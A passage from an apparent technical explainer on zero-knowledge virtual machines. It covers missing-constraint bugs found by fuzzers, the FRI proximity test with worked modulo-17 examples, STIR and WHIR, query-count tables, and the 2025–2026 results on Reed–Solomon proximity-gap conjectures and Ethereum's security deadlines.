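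Changing the program changes only the program table. The equations and the verifier stay the same. RISC Zero and SP1 are zkVMs of this kind. They run programs compiled for RISC-V, an open standard for machine instructions, so a developer can write ordinary Rust without knowing about polynomials. In RISC Zero, every output comes with a "receipt", a STARK that includes a version of the DEEP step (Bruestle and Gafni, 2023, *RISC Zero zkVM*).

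Most of the difficulty comes from the mismatch between field arithmetic and 32-bit processor arithmetic. SP1 works modulo the prime 2³¹ − 2²⁷ + 1, which is too small to hold every 32-bit number, and its arithmetic wraps around at that prime instead of at 2³². zkVMs therefore split each 32-bit number into bytes and add them with carries. For the lowest bytes a and b, with result c and carry k, the equation is a + b = c + 256k. With a = 200 and b = 100, the right answer is c = 44 and k = 1. But c = 300 and k = 0 also satisfy the equation, so the system needs two more rules, that k is 0 or 1 and that c is between 0 and 255. zkVMs usually enforce the second rule by looking c up in a table of all 256 byte values. Comparisons, shifts, signed numbers and division all need similar reconstruction. The full system for a production zkVM contains hundreds of thousands of polynomial equations, according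 to *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2026).

### When an equation is missing

The proof system guarantees only that some trace satisfies the equations the verifier uses. Suppose the designer of the Fibonacci example forgot to fix the second starting value. A prover could then claim an output of 4 with the trace 1, 10, 11, 4. The first value is right, each later number is the sum of the two before it modulo 17, and the last is 4, so every division leaves no remainder. Even if the verifier read the whole trace, it would find no error, because the trace satisfies every equation it checks.

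Without the missing rule, any of the 17 numbers could come second, so 17 traces satisfy the equations instead of one. Takahashi and colleagues define a correct system as one that has exactly one valid trace for any given program and input, ignoring differences such as padding. If there are more, a prover may be able to prove something false, and if there are none, an honest prover cannot prove a correct run.

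In 2025, RISC Zero shipped with an error that let its verifier accept a proof of a false result. Hochrainer, Wüstholz and Christakis (2025), in *Arguzz*, tested six zkVMs by imitating a dishonest prover. Their tool generates programs whose correct output is known, tampers with single instructions while the zkVM runs them, and gives the resulting proof to the unmodified verifier. One program computed the remainder of 7 divided by 5, which is 2. The tool made the machine read the register containing 7 for both operands, so it computed the remainder of 7 divided by 7 instead, and the verifier accepted a proof that 7 divided by 5 leaves a remainder of 0.

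The equations did not force the machine to keep the two operand registers apart. The flaw affected every instruction with three registers, and earlier security audits had missed it. HackenProof's *Circuit Breaker* dates the discovery to 15 May 2025. RISC Zero paid a $50,000 bounty, and the repair changed 11 files in the constraint system's code and 32 in the zkVM. NVD's *CVE-2025-52484 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists versions 2.0.0 to 2.0.2 as affected and shows GitHub's severity score of 2.7, or "low". The advisory reproduced in GitLab's *CVE-2025-52484* (2025) gives the developers' own rating, "Critical", which is more sensible because a zkVM exists to rule out such errors in execution.

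Ordinary testing rarely finds such errors, because an honest prover's trace satisfies the equations even if one is missing. Someone has to construct a false trace and check whether it passes. Wen and colleagues describe a case in OpenVM, another zkVM, that resembles the byte example above. The machine stores the 12-bit constant −1 as 4095, split into a low part of 255 and a high part of 15, since 255 + 15 × 256 = 4095. The high part must be below 16, but no rule enforced this. A prover could use 31 instead of 15 and make the machine calculate with 8191.

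Takahashi and colleagues found much cruder omissions in Valida, a zkVM with its own instruction set. Nothing required the first row of the processor table to be a real step, so a prover could fill the whole table with padding and obtain an accepted proof for any program without running it. Valida also didn't require the last instruction to be the one that stops the program. Its developers have fixed both problems.

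Automated tools find many of these errors, but far from all. Wen and colleagues collected 37 known bugs in six zkVMs, 28 of which were missing or weak constraints. Their tool BEAK, which focuses its tampering on cases where the processor's specification or the encoding needs special care, found 16 of the 28. The 12 it missed required changes to several cells at once or involved parts specific to one system. BEAK also found 14 new bugs, all since patched. In three unrelated zkVMs, a program could overwrite register x0, which must always contain 0. Takahashi and colleagues ran Arguzz for six hours on each of five zkVMs and found nothing, while their own tool, ZEBRA, reported 11 new bugs. Arguzz alters how the machine executes a program and lets the normal software fill in the rest of the tables. ZEBRA instead searches the tables directly, since a real attacker can write anything into them.

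ZEBRA can also prove that no second trace exists, but only for given inputs or small ranges of them, and in tests with random inputs it did so for 61 of 127 instructions. A general guarantee requires a mathematical proof about the equations. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* proves, for StarkWare's prover S-two, that if the tables satisfy the constraints, the program in the Cairo machine language runs to completion. AIR, short for algebraic intermediate representation, is the usual name for a system of trace constraints.

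Even a proof like that starts from the machine code, which may not do what the programmer wrote. While testing RISC Zero, Hochrainer and colleagues found a bug in version 1.80 of the Rust compiler, which mistranslated a logical expression. A zkVM with no bugs would still have produced a valid proof that the miscompiled program ran correctly.

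## FRI: testing that a long table comes from a low-degree polynomial

The checks on a trace and its quotient catch errors only if both tables come from low-degree polynomials, or very nearly do. The verifier holds only the root of a Merkle tree, so it must determine from a few openings whether the committed table is close to a Reed–Solomon codeword.

Without help, a verifier can't test whether a table comes from a low-degree polynomial unless it reads more entries than the polynomial has coefficients. Any four values fit some polynomial of degree at most 3, so four entries of the Fibonacci column can't show whether the whole column fits one, and the verifier needs at least a fifth. For a polynomial with 2²¹ coefficients, it would have to read more than two million entries.

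With the prover's help, the verifier needs to read only a few dozen entries for one round of testing. Ben-Sasson, Bentov and colleagues introduced such a test, FRI, in their 2018 paper *Fast Reed-Solomon Interactive Oracle Proofs of Proximity*. They cite the inefficiency of low-degree testing as one reason nobody had implemented Kilian's and Micali's arguments in a quarter of a century. SP1, RISC Zero, OpenVM, S-two and many other provers now use FRI.

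According to Boneh's *FRI and Proximity Proofs*, such a test must accept every codeword and reject, with high probability, every table that differs from all codewords in more than a fraction δ of its positions. It may accept or reject any other table.

### Folding a table in half

The polynomial through the honest Fibonacci trace was f(x) = 6 + 6x + 4x² + 2x³, modulo 17. Its even and odd powers separate into

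f(x) = (6 + 4x²) + x·(6 + 2x²)

With y in place of x², the two brackets are e(y) = 6 + 4y and o(y) = 6 + 2y, so f(x) = e(x²) + x·o(x²). The verifier draws a random number α, and the prover forms

g(y) = e(y) + α·o(y)

For α = 3 this is 7 + 10y. The new polynomial has two coefficients instead of four. Its table has half as many points, because x and −x have the same square. The twelve points of the old table have six distinct squares: 2, 4, 8, 9, 13 and 15. The rate stays at 1/3 because the number of coefficients and the number of points are both halved.

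The verifier can compute any entry of the new table from two entries of the old one. Adding f(x) and f(−x) cancels the odd powers and subtracting them cancels the even ones, which gives

g(x²) = (f(x) + f(−x))/2 + α·(f(x) − f(−x))/(2x)

Take x = 3, so −x is 14 modulo 17. The table holds f(3) = 12 and f(14) = 4. Half their sum is 8. Their difference is also 8, and dividing it by 2 × 3 = 6 gives 7, because 6 × 7 = 42, which is 8 modulo 17. Combining the two values gives 8 + 3 × 7 = 29, which is 12 modulo 17. This matches g(9) = 97, which is also 12 modulo 17.

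The prover then folds g in the same way. If the second challenge is 5, the result is 7 + 5 × 10 = 57, which reduces to 6 in the field. Two folds have turned a polynomial with four coefficients into a single number.

Repeated folding only works if the squares again form pairs of opposite numbers, as 2 and 15, 4 and 13, and 8 and 9 do here. They do because there are 16 nonzero numbers modulo 17, and 16 is a power of two. Modulo 23, the 22 nonzero numbers have 11 squares, no two of which are opposite, so the prover could fold only once. SP1's prime, 2³¹ − 2²⁷ + 1, allows 27 halvings because it is one more than 15 × 2²⁷. *Elliptic Curve Fast Fourier Transform (ECFFT) Part II* (Ben-Sasson, Carmon and colleagues, 2024) removed the restriction for all sufficiently large fields by taking the points from elliptic curves. It uses the curves only for their geometry, so an efficient algorithm for discrete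 logarithms would not affect these proofs.

### Committing first, querying afterwards

FRI has two phases. In the commit phase, the prover sends the Merkle root of the first table, receives a challenge, and folds the table. It repeats these steps with each folded table until only a constant is left, which it sends directly.

In the query phase, the verifier picks a random x and checks the corresponding positions in every table. With x = 3, it opens the first table at 3 and 14 and computes that the second table should hold 12 at position 9. It then opens the second table at 9 and 8 and finds the expected 12 and a 2. These two values fold to 7 + 5 × 10, which is 6 modulo 17 and matches the constant. The value at position 9 is both the result of the first fold and an input to the second.

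The verifier repeats this with fresh random starting points, each beginning a separate chain of queries. An honest prover passes every run.

As in any IOP, the prover must commit to each table before it learns the verifier's next challenge. If it knew the challenge in advance, it could choose a table that is not a codeword but folds to one under that challenge.

### Why a far table stays far

Such challenges exist, but they are rare. The false trace 1, 1, 2, 4 had the quotient 2x + 1 + 6/(x − 4), which differs from every polynomial of degree at most 1 in at least ten of the twelve positions. Folding it gives

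1 + 2α + (7 + 6α)/(y + 1)

The verifier expects the folded table to be constant. If α = 13, the fraction vanishes because 7 + 78 = 85 is a multiple of 17, and the false quotient folds into the constant 10. For each of the other 16 challenges, the six entries of the folded table are all different, so any constant the prover sends disagrees with at least five of the six, the same share as before the fold.

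The general argument compares two different challenges, α and β. Suppose each gives a folded table that differs from some codeword in at most 10% of positions. Then both folded tables match their codewords in at least 80% of positions. The difference between the folded tables is (α − β)·o, so o agrees with a low-degree polynomial in those positions, and so does e. Recombining e and o shows that f agrees with a low-degree polynomial in at least 80% of its own positions. So if a table is more than 20% away from every codeword, at most one challenge can bring its folded table within 10% of a codeword.

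This simple version allows the distance to halve in each round, which would ruin a test with many rounds. After 21 halvings, a distance of 20% could shrink to about one in ten million. Earlier tests lost a constant factor in every round, so their designers used very few rounds and made each one more complicated.

The loss shrinks when more than two challenges are involved. At rate 1/8, a 2025 bound by Ben-Sasson and colleagues implies that if 101 different challenges bring the folded table within 20% of the code, the original table was within 20.2%. The number 101 does not depend on the table's length and is tiny compared with a field of 2⁶⁴ elements. *Optimal Proximity Gap for Folded Reed-Solomon Codes via Subspace Designs* (Jeronimo, Liu and Rajpal, 2026) describes this behaviour as a proximity gap, meaning that either every combination of the tables is close to the code or only a small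 fraction are. For Reed–Solomon codes, researchers have proved a proximity gap only up to a distance that depends on the rate.

A dishonest prover can commit to a table that is closer to a codeword than the true fold, but each entry it changes fails the comparison with the previous table. The 2018 paper shows that, with high probability over the challenge, the share of entries that fail this comparison plus the new table's distance from the code is at least the old distance. This holds for distances up to half the minimum distance between codewords. Spreading the changes over many rounds does not noticeably reduce their total. A table that is 20% away from the code therefore passes one chain with probability of about 80%, and 100 chains with probability of about one in five billion.

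The challenges must come from a large field. For a table of N entries, the 2018 theorem allows a loss of up to 3N divided by the size of the field. With 2²⁴ entries and a field of 2⁶⁴ elements, that is about one in 366 billion. This loss is too high when a hash function supplies the challenges, because the prover can then retry. Provers that compute in small fields therefore draw their challenges from an extension, a larger field that contains the small one.

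### Rounds, queries and hash paths

Suppose the first table has 2²⁴ entries and rate 1/8, so an honest prover's polynomial has 2²¹ coefficients. Folding halves that number each round, so it takes 21 rounds to reach a constant. One chain reads two entries from each of 21 tables, or 42 entries. If the prover stores the entries for x and −x in the same leaf of the Merkle tree, each pair needs only one path. The first path has 23 hashes, the next has 22, and so on down to 3, for a total of 273 hashes per chain.

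The prover can avoid most of these hashes by using a larger folding factor. To fold by a factor of 8, it splits f into eight parts according to the remainder of each exponent after division by 8, then combines them with the weights 1, α, α², …, α⁷. Eight old entries then determine each new entry.

| Folding factor | Rounds | Entries read per chain | Hashes per chain | Size per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
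| 2 | 21 | 42 | 273 | 9.4 kB |
| 8 | 7 | 56 | 84 | 3.6 kB |
| 128 | 3 | 384 | 30 | 7.1 kB |

The sizes assume 16 bytes per entry and 32 bytes per hash. At a factor of 128, the entries take more space than the paths. At a factor of 8, 100 chains need about 360 kB before the prover removes hashes that several paths share. A prover can stop folding early and send the remaining coefficients, because the last few tables are so short that 100 chains would read most of their entries anyway.

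Ben-Sasson and colleagues fold by a factor of 4, so the tables after the first have a combined length of less than N/3. The prover computes them in fewer than 6N operations, which is about 100 million for this table. Producing the first table takes longer, because the time for the extension grows as N log N.

### The whole STARK

FRI completes the construction that began with the trace. A full proof proceeds as follows.

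1. The prover runs the program, writes down the trace, extends each column to a longer table and commits to the tables.
2. The verifier sends a random number r. The prover merges the quotients of all the rules and assertions with powers of r, and commits to the resulting table q.
3. The verifier sends a random point z that lies outside the tables, from a field much larger than they are. The prover replies with the values of the polynomials there. For the Fibonacci program these are f(z), f(4z), f(16z) and q(z).
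4. The verifier checks that these four numbers satisfy the merged equation. It needs no openings for this.
5. The verifier sends another random number, with which both parties merge the four claims from step 3 into a single table.
6. The prover and verifier run the commit phase of FRI on that table.
7. The verifier picks the starting points of the chains. The prover opens the columns and q there, and the verifier computes the merged table's entries from them. It then follows each chain down to the constant and accepts if every comparison succeeds.

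Steps 3 to 5 are the DEEP technique, which Ben-Sasson, Goldberg, Kopparty and Saraf proposed in 2019. As with a claimed output, f(z) = v holds only if (x − z) divides f(x) − v. In the small example, 0 is the only number modulo 17 that is in neither the table nor the trace, so let z = 0. The correct value is f(0) = 6, and (f(x) − 6)/x is the polynomial 6 + 4x + 2x². If the prover claims 7 instead, the quotient has an extra term, −1/x, and its table differs from every polynomial of degree at most 2 in at least nine of twelve positions. FRI will detect that this table is far from the code.

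The check at z covers the program's rules, so the chains of queries only have to show that the tables are close to codewords and that the values at z are correct.

If the trace must stay secret, the prover also masks each column by adding a random multiple of x^T − 1, which is zero at all the original points.

The verifier contributes only random numbers, so the BCS transformation can turn the conversation into a single document. Boneh calls the proximity test the key ingredient in this conversion, because the first five steps alone are sound only against a prover forced to send polynomials.

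### STIR and WHIR

In FRI, every table has the same rate, so the last rounds need as many queries as the first. STIR, by Arnon, Chiesa and colleagues (2024), lowers the rate each round. The prover might fold by a factor of 8, leaving an eighth of the coefficients, but make the new table half as long instead of an eighth as long. The rate then falls by a factor of 4 each time, from 1/2 to 1/8, 1/32 and so on.

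At a lower rate, codewords are further apart, so the test can require a larger distance. The number of queries needed at rate ρ is roughly proportional to 1/log(1/ρ). If the table at rate 1/2 needs 100 queries, the next four tables need 34, 20, 15 and 12, for a total of 181. FRI would need 100 for each of the five tables, or 500.

In STIR, the new table no longer lies on the squares, or higher powers, of the old points, so the verifier can't compare entries directly. It uses the old table to compute the fold at random points and requires the new polynomial g to take the same values there. To check that g(a) = v, the next round tests (g(x) − v)/(x − a), as in DEEP. A wrong value makes that quotient far from every codeword. Before choosing these points, the verifier asks for the value of g at one point outside the table, which commits the prover to a single polynomial.

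In the STIR team's experiments, STIR's arguments were 1.25 to 2.46 times smaller than FRI's. For a table of 2²⁴ entries at rate 1/4, the size fell from 154 to 94 KiB (1 KiB is 1,024 bytes), and the verifier computed 1,521 hashes instead of 2,821, but the prover took 14 seconds instead of 11. For a table of 2²⁹ entries at rate 1/2, the size fell from 430 to 189 KiB, but the prover took 640 seconds instead of 420. The extra prover time matters less in a full STARK, where the prover spends most of its time writing tables before the test begins.

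WHIR uses the fact that folding evaluates a polynomial in several variables, one variable at a time. The polynomial f(x) = 6 + 6x + 4x² + 2x³ is also F(x, x²), where F(a, b) = 6 + 6a + 4b + 2ab. Folding with α = 3 sets a to 3 and leaves 7 + 10b. Folding again with α = 5 sets b to 5 and leaves 6. The final constant in FRI is therefore F(3, 5), the value of F at a random point, which is what the verifier needs at the end of a sum-check. Zeilberger, Chen and Fisch used this in BaseFold (2023), which runs sum-check and folding side by side with the same challenges.

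*WHIR* (Arnon, Chiesa and colleagues, 2024) combined this idea with the falling rate of STIR. It tests whether a table is close to a codeword whose polynomial also satisfies a claimed sum. When the verifier computes a value from the old table, it adds the corresponding requirement to the sum instead of dividing, which avoids much of the arithmetic that the verifier does in STIR.

For polynomials with 2¹⁸ to 2³⁰ coefficients, at 128 bits of security and rate 1/2, the WHIR verifier takes 0.9 to 1.7 milliseconds and the arguments are 120 to 187 KiB long. At rate 1/16 the verifier takes 0.4 to 0.8 milliseconds and the arguments shrink to 56 to 87 KiB, but the prover's first table is eight times as long. Argument sizes are about the same as with STIR, so the main gain is in the verifier's time, which matters most when the verifier is itself part of a computation to be proved or runs on a blockchain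 that charges for every operation. *WHIR for Ethereum* considers it for combining large numbers of signatures, and *An Analysis of the WHIR Interactive Oracle Proof of Proximity* (Puškin, 2026) still counts it among the tests with the fastest known verifiers.

The comparison between STIR and FRI and the query counts stated for WHIR rely on the assumption that proximity gaps hold at larger distances than anyone has proved. Researchers refuted part of that assumption in 2025. zkSecurity's *Proximity Gaps* estimates that using only proven parameters makes proofs about twice as long.

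### Tests based on other codes

Ligero, from 2017, avoids repeated folding. The prover arranges its data in a rectangle, encodes every row and commits to the columns. The verifier asks for a random combination of the rows and receives it in full. It then checks that the combination is a codeword and opens a few columns to see whether they match. The argument that a random combination stays far from the code works for any code that has a good distance and is linear, meaning that sums and multiples of codewords are also codewords, so the prover can choose one that is fast to encode. But the proof contains whole rows and columns, so its length grows with the square root of the data size. With a million times more data, a Ligero proof is about a thousand times longer, whereas the length of a FRI proof grows only with about the square of the logarithm of the data size.

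BaseFold keeps FRI's folding but works with any code that can be folded, including codes over fields that lack the points FRI needs. However, it needs more queries. Its original analysis covers only distances at which a table has a single nearest codeword, and at those distances a query misses an error about half the time, even at a very low rate. The verifier therefore needs at least about 128 queries in each round for 128 bits of security. Ulrich Haböck gave a stronger analysis in 2024 for BaseFold with Reed–Solomon codes.

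Binius is designed for data made of bits. In SP1's field, a single bit takes as much space as a 31-bit number. *Polylogarithmic Proofs for Multilinears over Binary Towers* adapts BaseFold and FRI to binary fields, in which 1 + 1 = 0, so that the prover can commit to bits without this overhead. To pair up points in these fields, the prover can use a map such as x² + x, which takes the same value at x and x + 1. Squaring doesn't pair them up, because x and −x are the same element. But addition in a binary field has no carries, so ordinary integer arithmetic needs extra constraints.

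Bünz, Fenzi, Rothblum and Wang published TensorSwitch, the most recent of these alternatives, in November 2025, according to *TensorSwitch and the Reed-Solomon Proximity Gap Revolution*. It uses tensor codes, in which the prover arranges the data in a rectangle and encodes first the rows and then the columns. The prover can again choose the underlying code freely, but encoding twice squares both the rate and the distance. A code with rate 1/2 and distance 40% becomes one with rate 1/4 and distance 16%, so the table is longer and each random query is less likely to find an error.

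## How many positions must be read

A table that differs from every codeword in a fraction δ of its positions passes t independent chains of FRI comparisons with probability of about (1 − δ)^t. To bring that below 2^(−λ), the verifier needs at least

t = λ / log₂(1/(1 − δ))

chains. Designers usually count only the random starting position of each chain as a query, so t is the number of queries they quote for a proof system.

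A cheating prover can choose a table at any distance from the code, so the designer must set a threshold δ. The queries must catch every table further than δ from the code. A closer table resembles at least one low-degree polynomial, which the DEEP check at a random point z must catch. With a higher threshold, each query is more likely to catch a table beyond it, but more polynomials may lie within δ of the same table, and the prover can answer at z from whichever one suits it. Ben-Sasson and colleagues show that the prover's chance of success at this stage is at most on the order of L²k/q, where L is the largest number of codewords within δ of any table, k is the number of coefficients and q is the size of the field.

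### Three thresholds

The most cautious choice is the unique decoding distance, (1 − ρ)/2. Two different codewords of rate ρ differ in more than a fraction 1 − ρ of their positions, so at most one codeword can be within half that distance of a given table. The twelve-entry tables of the Fibonacci example have rate 1/3, so this choice allows four wrong entries.

The Johnson bound is 1 − √ρ, or five wrong entries out of twelve. Several codewords may be within this distance of the table, but at any fixed distance below the bound, their number stays under a constant that does not depend on the table's length.

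Capacity is 1 − ρ, or eight wrong entries out of twelve. A polynomial with k coefficients can be fitted through any k entries of a table, so every table lies within this distance of some codeword. Statements about closeness become trivial at this distance and beyond, as Veridise's *Proximity Gap and Correlated Agreement* points out.

At rate 1/8 the three thresholds are 43.75%, 64.6% and 87.5%. One query then contributes 0.83, 1.5 or 3 bits of security. For a soundness error of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ the verifier needs these numbers of queries:

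| Rate | Unique decoding | Johnson bound | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 241 | 200 | 100 |
| 1/4 | 148 | 100 | 50 |
| 1/8 | 121 | 67 | 34 |
| 1/16 | 110 | 50 | 25 |

Each query gives exactly twice as many bits of security at capacity as at the Johnson bound, because it misses an error with probability ρ instead of √ρ. For a table of 2²⁴ entries at rate 1/8, one chain takes about 3.6 kB when the prover folds by a factor of 8. The 67 chains needed at the Johnson bound then take 240 kB, and the 34 needed at capacity take 122 kB.

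These counts leave out two things. The first is the error from unlucky folding challenges, which depends on the size of the field. If *a* of the *q* field elements are challenges that turn a bad table into a good one, the prover escapes detection with probability *a*/*q*, however many queries follow. Only a larger field or a tighter proven bound on *a* helps.

The second is proof-of-work, which reduces the number of queries in proofs whose challenges come from a hash function. Before deriving the query positions, the prover must find a number that, hashed together with its earlier messages, gives an output starting with, say, 20 zero bits. This takes an honest prover about a million attempts in total, while a cheating prover that retries offline needs about a million for every retry. The queries then need to supply only 80 of the 100 bits, and at rate 1/8 the query counts fall to 97, 54 and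 27. Proof-of-work doesn't help against a live verifier, which gives the prover only one set of positions.

### Proximity gaps

Folding is safe at a given threshold only if a bad pair of half-length tables gives a bad combination for almost every random weight. A proximity gap guarantees this. For any tables f and g, either f + z·g is close to the code for every z in the field, or it is close for almost none. Ben-Sasson, Carmon and colleagues stress in *Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes* that a roughly even split cannot occur. Veridise compares this to two straight lines in a plane, which meet nowhere, at one point or everywhere.

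The formal definition has three parameters: a distance γ, a number of exceptions *a*, and a proximity loss ε\*. A code has proximity gaps up to γ if the following holds for all tables *f* and *g* and every distance γ′ ≤ γ. Whenever *f* + *z*·*g* is within γ′ of a codeword for at least *a* values of *z*, there are codewords *u* and *v* such that *f* agrees with *u* and *g* agrees with *v* on the same set of positions, which contains at least a fraction 1 − γ′ − ε\* of all positions.

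If f differs from u in 10% of the positions and g differs from v in a different 10%, a combination of f and g can be wrong in 20%. If f and g are wrong in the same positions, every combination is wrong only there. This property, called correlated agreement, explains why all the combinations are close once enough of them are.

### Proved up to the Johnson bound

Ben-Sasson, Carmon and colleagues (2020) proved in *Proximity Gaps for Reed-Solomon Codes* that these codes have proximity gaps without loss up to the Johnson bound. For a table of n entries, their bound on the number of exceptions was n up to the unique decoding distance and of order n² from there to the Johnson bound.

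Their proof runs a decoding algorithm on f + Z·g, with Z left as a variable. The algorithm stops working at the Johnson bound, and Harsha, Kumar and Saptharishi (2026) show why in *Reed-Solomon Codes at Capacity*. Suppose the table has the value yᵢ at xᵢ, and we want to find every polynomial f with k coefficients that agrees with the table in at least A positions.

1. The algorithm looks for a nonzero polynomial Q(X, Y) that vanishes to order m at all n points (xᵢ, yᵢ). This imposes about n·m²/2 linear conditions on the coefficients of Q.
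2. It allows only those terms for which Q(X, f(X)) has degree below mA. About m²A²/(2k) coefficients remain free.
3. If there are more coefficients than conditions, a suitable Q exists. This happens when A is greater than √(nk).
4. For any f that agrees with the table in A positions, Q(X, f(X)) has A zeros of order m but a degree below mA. It must therefore be zero everywhere, so Y − f(X) is a factor of Q, and the algorithm finds f by factoring.

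Agreement in more than √(nk) of n positions is a share above √ρ, which means a distance below 1 − √ρ.

In their 2025 paper, Ben-Sasson and colleagues reduced the number of exceptions below the Johnson bound from order n² to order n. How much this matters depends on the size of the field. For the table of 2²⁴ entries at rate 1/8, with a field of about 2¹²⁴ elements and a threshold of 60%, their theorem allows about 28,000 exceptions per table entry, which gives an error of 2⁻⁸⁵. The 2020 bound is more than n times larger, so it would have guaranteed an error of 2⁻⁶¹ at best. Just below the unique decoding distance, the error is under 2⁻¹⁰¹, so a designer who raises the threshold to reduce the number of queries may need a larger field. The count of 67 queries is also slightly too low, because the number of exceptions grows without limit as the threshold approaches the Johnson bound. At 60%,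 the verifier needs 76 queries.

### The conjecture up to capacity

Nobody knew of a reason for proximity gaps to end at the Johnson bound, and the 2020 paper conjectured that they continue up to capacity. At a distance η below capacity, the number of exceptions would grow only polynomially in n and 1/η. If true, the conjecture would halve the number of queries. According to zkSecurity, many projects assumed it was true.

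A counting argument is enough to cast doubt on it very close to capacity. A random table matches a given codeword on a given set of A positions with probability q^(−A). There are q^k codewords, and many ways to choose the A positions for each. At rate 1/8 over a field of 2¹²⁴ elements, the expected number of matches is enormous as long as A is below 12.95% of the table, and capacity corresponds to 12.5%. So at distances between 87.05% and 87.5%, a random table has, on average, that many codewords in range.

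If f and g are random, so is every combination f + z·g, and nearly all of these combinations should be close to the code at such distances. Correlated agreement requires f and g to both match codewords on the same positions, which is far less likely. Just inside the 87.05% line, a random pair almost never does so.

### What the papers of autumn 2025 refuted

Four papers on the question appeared between 28 October and 6 November 2025. The first, Diamond and Gruen's *On the Distribution of the Distances of Random Words* (2025), disproved the conjecture in its original form, in which the exceptions grow as a fixed power of both n and 1/η. The disproof holds for every choice of the powers. Its counterexamples lie very close to capacity and use codes whose rate tends to zero as the table grows. Diamond and Gruen warn that many deployed systems may be less secure than people had assumed.

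Crites and Stewart (2025), in *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures*, disproved three conjectures that reach up to capacity:

- the correlated agreement conjecture from the 2020 paper
- a stronger version used for WHIR, called mutual correlated agreement, in which f and g must match codewords on the entire set of positions where a combination matches its nearby codeword
- the conjecture behind DEEP-FRI that few codewords lie within range of any table, which already contradicted older results in coding theory

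They proposed repaired versions that cover a slightly smaller range of distances, ending where counting no longer rules them out. They also proved that correlated agreement with a small enough error implies a bound on the number of codewords in range. Proving the repaired conjectures therefore also requires solving the list-decoding problem of how far from a table one can go before the number of codewords in range becomes very large.

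Ben-Sasson and colleagues found failures much further from capacity. For every fixed power of n, there is a rate at which allowing that many exceptions is not enough, even at a constant distance below capacity. At rate 1/16, failures begin at the Johnson bound, which is 75%. They constructed tables f and g for which nearly every combination differs from some codeword in at most 75% of positions, although the pair agrees jointly with codewords on at most an eighth of the positions. There are nearly n² such combinations, while a theorem limits the number to order n just below the bound.

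These constructions use binary fields. For prime fields, the paper found only mild failures. With a field of (2³¹ − 1)⁴ elements, about 2¹²⁴, and a rate just under 1/2, every combination can be within 50% of the code while the pair is jointly 50.4% away, with capacity at 50.8%. *Proximity Gaps Conjecture Fails Near Capacity over Prime Fields* (Kambiré, April 2026) turns a sketch by Krachun and Kazanin into a proof that proximity gaps fail for a family of codes over prime fields, at distances of order 1/log n below capacity.

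The 2025 paper also showed that a larger field cannot always compensate. If a table can have more than q codewords in range, some pair of tables has at least q/(2n) bad challenges, so the soundness error is at least 1/(2n). For 2²⁴ entries, this minimum is about one in 34 million, however large q is.

The fourth paper, Goyal and Guruswami's *Optimal Proximity Gaps for Subspace-Design Codes and (Random) Reed-Solomon Codes* (2025), proved proximity gaps up to any fixed distance below capacity for two relatives of Reed–Solomon codes and for Reed–Solomon codes with randomly chosen evaluation points. But FRI can't use random points, because it needs points whose squares keep forming pairs of opposite numbers. One of the relatives, the folded Reed–Solomon code, bundles several consecutive values into a single symbol. Jeronimo and colleagues independently proved a similar result, which needs roughly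 1/η² values per symbol to come within η of capacity. For one percentage point, that is about 10,000 values, and the verifier would have to read all of them for every query.

### What this meant for deployed systems

Consider a system at rate 1/8 whose designers chose 34 queries to get 100 bits of security under the conjecture. Without the conjecture, they can still rely on the Johnson bound, under which 34 queries give at most 51 bits. But this limit on what can be proved doesn't give anyone a way to break the system in 2⁵¹ attempts. In the obvious attack, the prover fits a polynomial through an eighth of a bad table and succeeds if all the queries fall there, which happens with probability 2⁻¹⁰². The counting argument suggests that some polynomials agree with 12.95% of the table, which would raise the probability to about 2⁻¹⁰⁰ if the prover could find one.

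The refutations therefore removed the reason to believe the higher figure, but they did not show that the lower one is the true level. A counterexample is a pair of specially constructed tables. An attacker would need such tables to arise from a false claim about a real program, over the field and at the rate and threshold that the system uses. Ben-Sasson and colleagues came closest to such an attack, with a cheating strategy against a STARK with DEEP for the impossible circle of numbers, in which each number is 1 more than the one before. With probability of order 1/n, the strategy brings the prover's tables closer to the code than they should be, but it must start from a table with more than q codewords in range.

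zkSecurity describes two ways to respond. A project can move to proven thresholds, which roughly doubles the verifier's time as well as the proof size. Or it can retreat just far enough to avoid the counterexamples, at a cost of 2–3%. At rate 1/8 and 128 bits, this means 44 queries instead of 43. The prover's work hardly changes in either case, since it depends mainly on the rate.

The Ethereum Foundation, a non-profit that supports the Ethereum blockchain, chose the first option for the systems it wants to rely on. Its *L1-zkEVM Roadmap 2026* describes a plan to let the computers that secure the network check proofs instead of re-executing transactions. The proofs would come from zkEVMs, which are zkVMs for Ethereum transactions. "The new question is whether they can prove soundly enough," George Kadianakis of the foundation's cryptography team says in Brave New Coin's *Ethereum shifts focus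 from speed to security with new 2026 deadline*.

The foundation set three deadlines, according to TodayOnChain. By February 2026, every team had to enter its parameters into soundcalc, a shared tool for calculating security. By May, the systems had to reach 100 bits of provable security, and by the end of the year, 128 bits with proofs of at most 300 kB. CryptoSlate's *Ethereum Foundation refocuses to security over speed* adds that the last stage requires a formal security argument for how a system combines proofs of proofs.

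The size limit is hard to meet. At rate 1/8 and the Johnson bound, 128 bits of security require 86 queries. At 3.6 kB per chain, these take 308 kB before the prover removes shared hashes. At capacity, 43 queries would be enough and would take 154 kB. Proof-of-work, a lower rate or a test such as WHIR can reduce the size.

As of August 2026, deployed systems aimed for 128 bits of security but fully reached them only if the conjectures held, according to the Ethereum Foundation's *Raising machine-checked security benchmarks to advance hash-based SNARKs through agentic collaboration* (2026). It announces a public competition in which people use AI agents to raise the proven security of one set of parameters towards 128 bits. The proof assistant Lean checks every entry.

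### The Proximity Prize and the results of September 2026

Shortly before the refutations appeared, the foundation had also announced the Proximity Prize, nominally worth a million dollars, for settling how far proximity gaps extend. *Open Problems in List Decoding and Correlated Agreement* (Arnon, Boneh and Fenzi, 2026) sets out the main challenges. For each of the rates 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, and a target error such as 2⁻¹²⁸, the task is to find up to what distance mutual correlated agreement holds and the number of codewords in range stays small.

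Two results answered much of this in September 2026. Brakensiek, Chen, Putterman, Zhang and Zheng first found an algorithm that lists all codewords within any fixed distance below capacity. It extends the method with the polynomial Q by giving Q the first d derivatives of f as inputs, in addition to X and f(X). The decoder does not know these derivatives, but a Taylor expansion relates them to the values of f, which makes enough of the conditions redundant. A nonzero Q then exists even if f agrees with the table in only slightly more than k positions. All polynomials within the chosen distance of the table solve a differential equation, and an earlier algorithm by Swastik Kopparty finds them.

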